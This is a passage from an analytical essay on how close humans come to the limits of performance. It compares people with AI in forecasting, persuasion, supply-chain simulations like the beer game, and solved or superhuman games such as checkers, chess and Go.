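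In the worst cases, then, even the cleverest engineer can guarantee no better result than flipping a coin would. Practical problems are rarely that bad, and programs routinely solve some with hundreds of thousands of switches. Similarly, no program can determine for *every* other program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers often prove that the one they are working on will. Hardness limits what anyone can guarantee across a whole class of problems, but we can infer little from it about how much better someone could run a particular refinery.

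### Walsh and Yampolskiy on how far away the limits are

Walsh thinks intelligence may also have limits that nobody can derive from physics or logic. His example is Dunbar's number, which comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates and implies that a person can maintain 100–250 stable relationships. He thinks similar limits may emerge from intelligence because it is also complex. The example is weak evidence that such limits are close to human intelligence. Group size increases with brain size in these data, so Dunbar's number looks like a limit of human brains that a larger brain might exceed.

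Walsh also expects diminishing returns. If each improvement to an AI system is half as large as the one before, the system can improve forever without becoming more than twice as good. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that diminishing returns don't have to lead to a ceiling, because the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots$ grows without limit. This is true, but the sum grows so slowly that a mind improving in this way would soon seem to have reached a ceiling. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20.

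Yampolskiy agrees that intelligence has limits but thinks they may be too far away to matter in practice. He also points out that a superintelligence wouldn't have to solve unsolvable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. This is his best argument, because an unsolvable problem makes people and machines equal only on that problem. His suggestion that quantum computers could get around most of the limits from computational complexity is less convincing. They can't solve undecidable problems, and researchers don't expect them to solve the hardest search problems quickly. Neither he nor Walsh measures how close people are to a limit on any task.

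### The prediction about political forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, because speed doesn't matter in most areas. They think much of the error in forecasting and persuasion is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit".

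"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". The prediction is strongest for teams of people, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". The paper makes the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". It leaves open how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience or a tendency to set probabilities too high or too low.

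For yes-or-no forecasts, irreducible error has an exact meaning. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event has a probability $p$ and the forecaster says $f$, the average score is

$$p(1-p)+(f-p)^2.$$

If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and the forecaster says 60%, the score averages 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, and even a perfect forecaster can't average below 0.21. But the 70% depends on the available information, so a forecaster who finds more can do better. Someone who has read the local results of every recent by-election may know that the candidate's chance is really 95%, which lowers the minimum average score to about 0.05.

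Daniel Reeves, who thinks top forecasters may be close to the limit, points to a study he co-wrote in 2010. It compared prediction markets, where people bet on events, with a simple statistical model. The markets' typical errors were only 3% smaller for sports results and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. The blogger Scott Alexander objects in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten) that sports leagues deliberately match teams evenly, which leaves little to predict. The markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points in the sports data, while professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting website, beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions.

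By Alexander's admittedly rough estimates, if today's good forecasters gave 50% to an event that then happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54–62%. This gain is small on any single question but could greatly benefit a government or company that makes hundreds of decisions.

Metaculus runs the contest closest to the terms of the prediction, in which a team of ten professionals competes against a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots lost by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. On a yes-or-no question, losing by 20 points means giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the opponent did, and losing by 0.26 means giving it about 0.26% less.

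The defeat in 2025 was clear. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 29 points for the margin. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, and four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. The AI team did not outperform the human team, so the prediction held.

AI has done better in other contests. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The Cup ranks entrants separately, so it doesn't show that AI can beat a team of trained people. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares AI's earlier tournament successes to exhibition results.

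He also explains how AI could surpass the best human forecasters. It can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. Speed does help forecasting, because it brings in more information, which reduces error that had seemed irreducible.

A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters'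 predictions, but its objection is directly relevant to the prediction, which stressed teams.

Some of the ForecastBench questions came with a market price, and copying it is an easy way to get a good score. Dominus (2026, *The copier line*) calculates that no entrant, human or AI, clearly did better than copying the price. On those questions, parity between humans and AI may show only that both stayed close to the market.

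Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, but we would also see a tie if AI were overtaking people. The bots nearly closed a 20-point gap within about a year, and their small gain since the spring could be chance. Two close results aren't enough to tell whether the bots have reached a ceiling.

There is also evidence that people make avoidable errors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Errors that are repeatedly in the same direction are unlikely to be purely random. Some experts reply that these were all one mistake, because AI's abilities tend to advance together.

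Political forecasting also differs from running a machine. An engineer needs to know what will happen *if* she closes a valve, but most tournament questions aren't conditional. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in late 2026 still thought AI was worse than the best people at conditional forecasting.

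### The prediction about persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and rated it again. AI shifted their ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. It also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

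This doesn't meet the terms of the prediction, because people lose nothing by changing a rating. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. Giving does cost money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, since people often donate to charity voluntarily. They wanted evidence about persuading someone to do something dangerous, so by their standard the prediction remains untested.

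The results do count against their reason for making it. If the debaters had been near the limit of persuasion, AI could not have moved opinions about 50% further than they did. The lead was smaller when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

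Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They coached the debaters for about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Separately, they limited the AI to roughly a debater's message length and writing speed. The last column compares each condition with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment, which is why the debaters' deficit is larger than 4.6.

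| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, to within about 1.7 points. Slowing the AI cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. This suggests the debaters were close to the bounded optimum for someone who writes 34 words a minute, although a different AI might have done more with 55 words. They were well below the task ceiling because they couldn't deliver enough information in the time.

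Simple tools might have helped the participants, but the experiment prevented them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. It therefore didn't test the well-equipped humans in whom Narayanan and Kapoor had most confidence. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also expected speed to be irrelevant in most areas, and it seems to explain most of AI's lead in one of the two areas they picked.

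## Experiments in which people run simulated systems

A simulated town or supply chain is much more like a power station than an election is, and researchers can have many people run the same simulation.

### The mayors of Lohhausen

In 1983 the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues described an experiment in which 48 participants each served as mayor of Lohhausen, an imaginary small town whose economy depended on a municipal watch factory. The computer model had more than 2,000 variables. Each participant governed for ten simulated years, over eight sessions of about two hours each. Mayors could set taxes, build houses and run the factory almost as they liked, but they had to question the experimenter to find out how the town worked.

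Some towns prospered, and others ran out of money and had high unemployment. The successful mayors made more decisions, asked more often why things happened and checked what their measures had done. The unsuccessful ones tended to jump from one topic to the next or to focus on a small problem they knew how to solve.

Scores on intelligence tests hardly predicted who would do well at running the simulated town. Each person's score came from a single run, though, and the noise in such scores can hide a correlation. In 2015 Matthias Stadler and colleagues combined the results of dozens of later studies and found an average correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence and performance on simulated systems. The town result is therefore weak evidence that a cleverer brain would not be much better at running complex systems.

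Nobody has calculated the best possible result for Lohhausen, so the experiment can't show how close the best mayors came to it. It does show that the worst mayors performed far below what human brains can do, since other participants did much better.

### The beer distribution game

The beer distribution game, a simpler simulation that MIT developed for teaching management, does have a calculated benchmark. Four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player receives an order from the next player down the chain, ships what they can, and decides how much to order from the next player up. Beer usually arrives three or four weeks after it is ordered. Players pay $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1 a week for each case they owe but can't deliver. They may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers want.

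Customers order four cases a week until week 5, and eight a week from then on. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, the working paper behind his well-known 1989 article, Sterman (1987) compared the costs of 11 teams with those of a simple ordering rule.

| Average cost | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 | $2,028 |
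| Best version of the rule | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 | $204 |

The teams spent ten times as much as they would have by following the rule. Typically, stocks ran out along the whole chain, everybody ordered more and more, and then far too much beer arrived. Customers' orders had risen by four cases a week, but the factory's orders rose by 28, to an average peak of 32. Sterman discarded 37 of his 48 game records because of bookkeeping errors. Teams in the discarded games tended to do slightly worse, so the true average cost was probably higher.

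In simplified form, the rule is

$$O=\max\{0,\;L+\alpha\,(T-S-\beta Q)\}.$$

Here $O$ is the order, $L$ is the order the player expects to receive, $S$ is the stock minus any beer owed, $Q$ is the beer on order that hasn't arrived, and $T$ is the target. Each week the player makes up a share $\alpha$ of the shortfall, and takes a share $\beta$ of the undelivered beer into account.

Suppose a player expects an order for 8 cases and has 4 in stock, 20 on the way and a target of 28. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, she orders 8 + 28 − 4 − 20 = 12. If she ignores the beer on the way ($\beta=0$), she orders 32. Next week her stock is still low, and she orders a similar amount again.

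Sterman fitted the rule to each of the 44 players, and it explained 71% of the variation in their orders on average. The best value of $\beta$ was 1, but the players averaged 0.34. He compares them to a diner who is still hungry and orders another dinner every time the waiter passes. One factory manager ignored undelivered beer completely, ordered up to 50 cases a week and later had 69 cases in stock. Another had the same information and faced even wilder swings in his distributor's orders, but he counted all the undelivered beer, and his own orders varied less than the ones he received.

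Sterman also replaced the players with the fitted rules, which removed week-to-week inconsistency but kept the players' habits. Costs fell by only about 5%, so most of the loss came from the habits.

The comparison behind the tenfold gap is partly unfair to the players. Sterman chose the best values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $T$ by testing them on the same demand that the players couldn't foresee. The benchmark also assumes that all four players follow the rule, and a distributor who orders sensibly can't keep costs to $54 if the wholesaler panics. According to *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues, 2017), nobody knows the best policy for a player whose teammates order irrationally.

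Surprise and distrust don't fully explain the swings in orders, though. In a 2014 study, Rachel Croson, Karen Donohue, Elena Katok and Sterman told players beforehand that customers would order the same amount every week. Orders still swung, and the swings grew further up the chain. The swings shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers removed players' uncertainty about what their teammates would do.

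### Blaming the customers

After each game, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. When he showed them that the real orders were flat, some refused to believe it. Few suggested that the players had caused the wave themselves.

Sterman calls this an "open-loop" view, in which events cause problems and decisions respond to them but don't cause later events. It makes learning harder, because players who blame the customers will try to forecast demand better, and even a perfect forecast wouldn't help them if they forget the beer already on its way.

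He is a little hard on the players at the top of the chain, because the open-loop view was much less wrong about the individual than about the team. The orders that reached the factory really did rise and collapse. For the factory manager, that trouble came from outside, and he had no direct way of knowing that customers hadn't caused it.

### When is the tank fullest?

People also make mistakes about delays and feedback in problems with no feedback. The table shows how many cubic metres of water flow into and out of a power station's storage tank each hour. The tank starts with 20 cubic metres. At the end of which hour is it fullest, and at the end of which is it emptiest?

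| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water in | 6 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Water out | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 |

The tank is fullest after hour 5, with 35 cubic metres, because it keeps filling for as long as more water flows in than out. It is emptiest after hour 9, with 17 cubic metres, because the level keeps falling for as long as more flows out than in. Tempting wrong answers are hour 3 for the first question, because the most water flows in then, and hour 7 for the second, because the most flows out.

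In experiments published in 2009, Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman gave a problem like this to highly educated adults, many with technical training. They showed them a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Nearly everyone could say when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest, and only about a third could say when it was emptiest. Many assumed that the number of people in the store followed the same pattern as the number entering, a mistake that Cronin and colleagues call the *correlation heuristic*.

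The researchers replaced the graph with bar charts, tables and plain text, and also tried fewer numbers, more familiar settings and stronger incentives. None of these changes solved the problem. They concluded that it came from a failure to grasp how things accumulate, rather than from trouble reading graphs or a lack of mental capacity.

This matters for technology because many quantities an operator cares about are accumulations, such as the water in a boiler or the heat in a reactor. An operator who thinks the level falls as soon as the inflow drops will act at the wrong time.

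### How many variables people can relate

Limited working memory is the other common explanation. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues measured how many variables a person can relate at once. Their participants were 30 academics and graduate students who were used to interpreting data.

The participants interpreted bar charts of interactions between variables. For example, if load shortens a pump's life more in hot weather than in cold, two variables interact. If that difference is greater with cheap oil than with good oil, three do. The charts in the experiment dealt with everyday subjects and stayed in view, so the participants didn't have to memorise the data. They were clearly less accurate and less confident with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing. Halford and colleagues put the limit at about four, even lower than the seven Towell assumed.

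People get around this limit by grouping parts of the system. An operator can treat five pumps and their valves as one thing, "the water supply", and relate it to the demand for steam. While she does this, she can't see how one valve in the group affects the steam. In a system like Lohhausen, with thousands of variables, the choice of groups probably matters a great deal.

But limited working memory is a poor explanation for people's failures in the beer game and the tank problem. The good ordering rule uses three quantities (expected orders, stock and undelivered beer), and the tank problem needs only two. Both are within Halford's limit, and the tank problem can be solved with pencil and paper.

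### Programs that play the beer game

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues trained a neural network to take one of the four seats, using trial and error over many simulated games and scoring it on the whole team's costs. When its teammates followed a sound rule, the network's orders were close to the best ones, which can be calculated for that rule in some versions of the game. When its teammates ordered the way people do, it did significantly better than the sound rule would have done in its place, so a good player can limit the damage that bad teammates cause.

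Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had copies of a language model play all four roles in a simulated supply chain and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Several older models did worse than the students. GPT-5 mini, without any special preparation, had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had costs 77% lower.

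The untrained models were unreliable, however. In 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's total costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst game. Long and colleagues noticed that such models, like people, overreact to shortages and overlook goods they have ordered but not yet received. Having Qwen decide each order by a majority vote among 10 or 100 of its own answers made no real difference, so the errors, like those of Sterman's players, were mostly systematic rather than random.

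They then trained Qwen on simulated games with random demand and tested it on the standard pattern:

| Qwen-3 4B, 30 games | Average cost | Worst game |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| After training | 952 | 1,353 |

This is a fairer benchmark than Sterman's, because nobody had tuned the model to the demand it would face, and each copy saw only its own part of the chain. The published percentages are slightly inconsistent, but they imply that the student teams' costs averaged between 5,900 and 6,900, six or seven times the trained model's. The model had far more practice than the students, but the lowest possible cost doesn't depend on practice. It can't be higher than the model's cost, so the students were at least that far above it.

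Language models don't all do this well. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model play the retailer and used fixed formulas for the other roles. With DeepSeek-V3, total costs ranged from 19,400 to 56,100, depending on how the researchers organised its reasoning. Costs were lowest when several copies of the model discussed the order, but the same arrangement produced the highest costs with GPT-4.1. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that structured guidance from people can make a model's reasoning in the game more reliable.

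Language models also neglect beer that has been ordered but not delivered, even though they don't have a human working memory. They may have learned this from human writing. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, ran language models through nine experiments on business decisions and found that they often reproduced people's typical biases, but not the variation between people. Whatever the cause, training removed most of Qwen's instability without enlarging its network.

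### Are the errors a good use of a limited brain?

Some psychologists would say it is unfair to call these players irrational. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that human intelligence has the form it does because people have limited time, a single brain with fixed computing power, and no way to copy its contents into another. His example is the Rubik's cube. A computer can solve any cube in 20 moves or fewer by looking up the answer in a huge table. The fastest people use methods that take about 50 moves, but these make good use of a human brain because they fit into a short booklet.

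*Resource-rational analysis* turns this idea into a test. Out of the methods $h$ a person could use, each with its cost in effort, researchers predict that she will choose

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\,\bigl(E[\text{benefit of }h]-\text{cost of }h\bigr).$$

Some apparent biases are sensible on this view. Suppose a player's first guess at the right order is 16 cases too low, every case of error costs $1, and each round of further thought halves the error but takes effort worth $1.50. The first three rounds save $8, $4 and $2. A fourth would save only $1, so she should stop, still two cases too low. Psychologists call this pull towards the first guess *anchoring*. Korteling and colleagues count it among the distortions that evolution built into the brain, but here it results from stopping when more thought would save less than the effort is worth.

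Sterman similarly argues that players use his rule because it is simple, needs no knowledge of how the chain works, and eventually corrects its own mistakes. That explains why people use this kind of rule, but not why they set $\beta$ to 0.34, since counting all the undelivered beer takes hardly any more arithmetic.

The best version of the rule takes less thought than the bad ones. It sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 and never changes the forecast, so every week it brings the total of stock and undelivered beer up to the same number. Only the incoming order has reduced that total since the previous week, so after its first order the rule orders what the customer has just ordered, which a player could do by copying one number from one slip of paper to another.

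The first order is the difficult part because it sets the stock level for the rest of the game, but teams can afford mistakes there. If each of the four players ordered ten cases too many at the start and then copied, the extra stock would cost $20 a week, or about $650 over the game. Including the rule's $204 and the cost of some early shortages, the team would spend roughly half what real teams did.

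So the players were well below the bounded optimum for this game. A defender of resource rationality can still reply that they didn't know the game and had to find a rule as well as follow one. In most everyday tasks, it does no harm to ignore earlier actions that haven't yet taken effect, because there are few of them. Someone hammering in a nail, for example, sees the effect of each blow at once. If most of life is like that, a low $\beta$ may be a reasonable habit overall, even though it works badly in a supply chain.

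That is possible, but the reply needs evidence about how long the delays in ordinary life are. Showers and electric cookers also have delays, and people scald themselves and burn food. The reply also doesn't support the claim that people are close to the best possible at running technology, where long delays are common.

The result is also a problem for the opposite view. The better method that the players lacked was to copy a number, which an ordinary brain can easily do, so the beer game gives no reason to think that people need better brains.

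### Practice, displays and professional operators

If people struggle because of the methods they use, teaching should help, and some teaching does. In 2010 Sterman reported that MIT students got much better at problems like the tank after a half-semester course on how such systems behave. Korteling and colleagues doubt that simple training can do much about ingrained biases, but this course was longer and taught the principle behind one specific mistake.

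Experience alone helps less. Diana Wu and Elena Katok found in 2006 that training improved a team's results in the beer game only if the players could talk and work out a strategy together. In the 1990s Berndt Brehmer and Robert Allard had people direct simulated fire brigades whose reports arrived late. Even short delays made their performance much worse, and the participants didn't learn to allow for them.

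Better displays have had mixed results. In a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue, showing every player the stocks along the whole chain reduced the swings in orders but did not eliminate them. In 2016, Helen Fischer and Gonzalez gave 148 people a stock-and-flow problem and found fewer errors when the presentation drew attention to the overall pattern instead of single points. Cronin and colleagues had changed the format with little success, so a display's effect seems to depend on what it draws attention to, and not just on whether it is a graph or a table.

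Most participants in these experiments were students, not people who run systems such as power stations. Sterman's players included company executives, though, and Long and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which managers and students got comparable results in the beer game. In ten years of games with people from farming and land management, players did at least as badly as players usually do, and the older ones were slower to cut their orders when stocks piled up. But in 1992 Harald Schaub and Stefan Strohschneider found that managers did better than students at helping a simulated tribe of nomads in the Sahel, though neither group had expert knowledge of the task.

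Managers who play the beer game are beginners at it, but an operator may have run the same boiler for twenty years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to its new level with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target, as Sterman's players did. The student results are therefore a poor guide to routine operation, but a better guide to what happens when a fault makes the plant behave in a way nobody in the control room has seen before, since even experienced operators have no practice with that behavior.

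## Games in which the best play is known or machines far exceed people

Professional board game players have had the years of practice that most people in these experiments lacked. Computers have also worked out the best possible play for some games, so we can see how close the top players come to the task ceiling, the best result the task allows.

### Checkers and Marion Tinsley

Checkers, or draughts, has about $5\times10^{20}$ possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The project that produced the proof began in 1989.

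Schaeffer and colleagues worked from both ends of the game. With one piece left on the board, its owner has won. A computer can find the result of each two-piece position by looking at where each legal move leads, then do the same for three pieces, and so on. They did this for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Another program searched forward from the start of the game until every line it needed ended in one of those positions. It could skip most lines, because to prove that White can hold a draw, it needs only one good reply to each of Black's moves. The forward search covered about $10^{14}$ positions, or one in five million of the game's positions.

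Grandmasters had believed for decades that checkers was a draw. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in the analysis. But Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a position that masters considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook, the group's playing program, proved them wrong in less than a second.

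The best checkers player of all was Marion Tinsley, an American professor of mathematics. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses in the last 45 years of his life, out of thousands of games. The 2007 paper gives only three for 1950–1991. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but either is extraordinarily low.

Losses understate how many mistakes a player makes, because an opponent has to notice a mistake to profit from it. Most of Tinsley's opponents were content to play for a draw, but Chinook took risks. In their 1992 match, Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. Two of his seven losses therefore came in a single match against a program that was still far from perfect, so he was probably making slightly more mistakes than his record suggests.

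Tinsley's strength was his judgement rather than calculating more than the computer. In a 1990 game, as soon as Schaeffer played Chinook's tenth move, Tinsley told him he would regret it. Chinook was searching twenty moves ahead and rated its own position as better, but it would have had to search sixty moves ahead to see that the move lost. Schaeffer attributes Tinsley's judgement to experience. Tinsley could recite games he had played in the 1940s, and when he was young he reportedly studied checkers eight hours a day, five days a week. Halford's participants could relate only about four variables at once, and Tinsley's working memory was presumably not much larger, but decades of study had taught him what to look for.

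### Two chess endings

The backward method also works for chess. Computers have listed the result of every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. With these lists, known as endgame tables, anyone can check whether a move in such a position was a mistake.

In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed a table of the whole chess ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, and found that the bishops generally win. For more than a century, chess players had believed that the knight's side could hold a draw with a defensive set-up near a corner, which Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. The set-up only delays the bishops, though they can need up to 66 moves to win the knight. Human analysts had probably given up on the attack because it makes no visible progress for so long.

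Chess experts knew that a queen wins against a rook in the endgame, but they couldn't always achieve the win. The queen needs at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat a computer that defended with Thompson's table, but he failed to win within the fifty moves the rules allowed. The computer often moved its rook far away from its king, which textbooks advised against and Browne hadn't learned to punish. After studying the ending, he tried again from a new position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, at least 19 moves later than necessary.

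Some of the wins in the tables are beyond any expert. One, with six pieces on the board, takes 243 moves, and the Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster would be no better at it than someone who had learned chess the day before. Such positions hardly ever come up in real games, so players lose very little by not understanding them.

### What a rating gap means

Nobody has solved chess or Go from the starting position, so for whole games we can only compare people with the strongest programs. The usual measure is the Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, and a draw counts as half a win, A's expected score per game is

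$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

If B is 400 points ahead, A's expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. If B is 800 points ahead, the exponent is 2 and A's expected score is 1/101, or about 1%, equivalent to two draws and 98 losses in 100 games.

That is roughly the present gap in chess. In 2025 the highest-rated human player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated about 2,840, and the program Stockfish was rated about 3,650 on a widely used list of engine ratings. Programs earn their ratings almost entirely against each other, so the two ratings aren't directly comparable and the 1% is only an estimate.

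The gap in Go is larger. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that no human has reached a rating above 3,900, while Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the rating formula, a person rated 1,285 points lower would win about one game in 1,600. AlphaGo Zero's rating also depends on games between programs, because when a program always beats people, those games don't show how much stronger it is.

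Even these gaps don't show how far people are from the best possible play. In 2017 AlphaGo Master beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Ke Jie said afterwards that no human had even touched the edge of the truth of Go. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that a few months later a newer version, AlphaGo Zero, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, so AlphaGo Master was itself well below the best possible play.

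A large rating gap can also come from very small mistakes. Suppose one player always makes the best move, while each of the other's moves lowers her chance of winning by one percentage point. After 50 moves, a game that began level is lost. She will lose almost every game, even though each of her moves may look nearly perfect. But a boiler operator who is always slightly too slow to adjust the feedwater may do little harm, because no opponent is there to exploit the error.

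### Professional Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong programs became available to other players over the following year. Shin, Kim and colleagues used this to find out whether professionals had been playing as well as people can. Their 2023 paper, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021.

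For each position, the program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human one. The quality of the human move is then

$$100-(\text{win rate after KataGo's move}-\text{win rate after the human move}),$$

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the professional scores 97.

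The quality of moves hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Allowing for differences between players, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains add up to about 18 points. By KataGo's estimates, a professional who had made this improvement would, by move 60, have about a 68% chance of winning against an equally talented one who hadn't.

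Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by how early a move produced a sequence that nobody in the database had played before. As the database grows, new sequences should appear later, but after the programs arrived they suddenly began to appear earlier. The new moves were also better. Before AI, the first new move in a game was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, and afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse.

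Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of this improvement. Shin and colleagues tested this by removing the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found that the remaining moves had improved too. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where players could hardly have memorised the best moves, because 99% of games have reached a new sequence by move 21. But players may still have learned rules of thumb from the programs without understanding why they work.

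The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the change, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty improved the quality of play. *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence. Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but the result fits the timing well. The article also reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which move quality rose by about two percentage points and levelled off in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

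AI changed the first moves of the game much less. Beheim examined 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the disruption was modest and ended within a few years, and no major new family of openings appeared. Players seem to have needed less correction in the positions that occur in every game and that they had studied longest. This evidence is limited, because the first two moves leave few sensible choices, and eight combinations account for 90% of the games.

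### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players learned from the programs mostly by looking at their moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to take new chess ideas directly from AlphaZero's network and teach them to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. But in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in its network many of the concepts that human players use, so centuries of human study had evidently found much of what matters in chess.

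AlphaZero's network turns every chess position into a long list of numbers, $z$. Schut and colleagues took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and one it rejected, and searched for a list of weights, $v$, that solves

$$\min_v\ \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ at every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ comes from the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ from the rejected one. The weighted sum $v\cdot z$ must be at least as high on the preferred line as on the rejected one at every step, and minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the total size of the weights, keeps most of them at zero. The resulting $v$ should represent one idea that the preferred plan follows and the other doesn't. Other positions with the same pattern then serve as puzzles for teaching that idea.

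Schut and colleagues tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't yet learned it, and eliminated the 97.6% that failed this test. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in human games accounted for them too well.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving ideas. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

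| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
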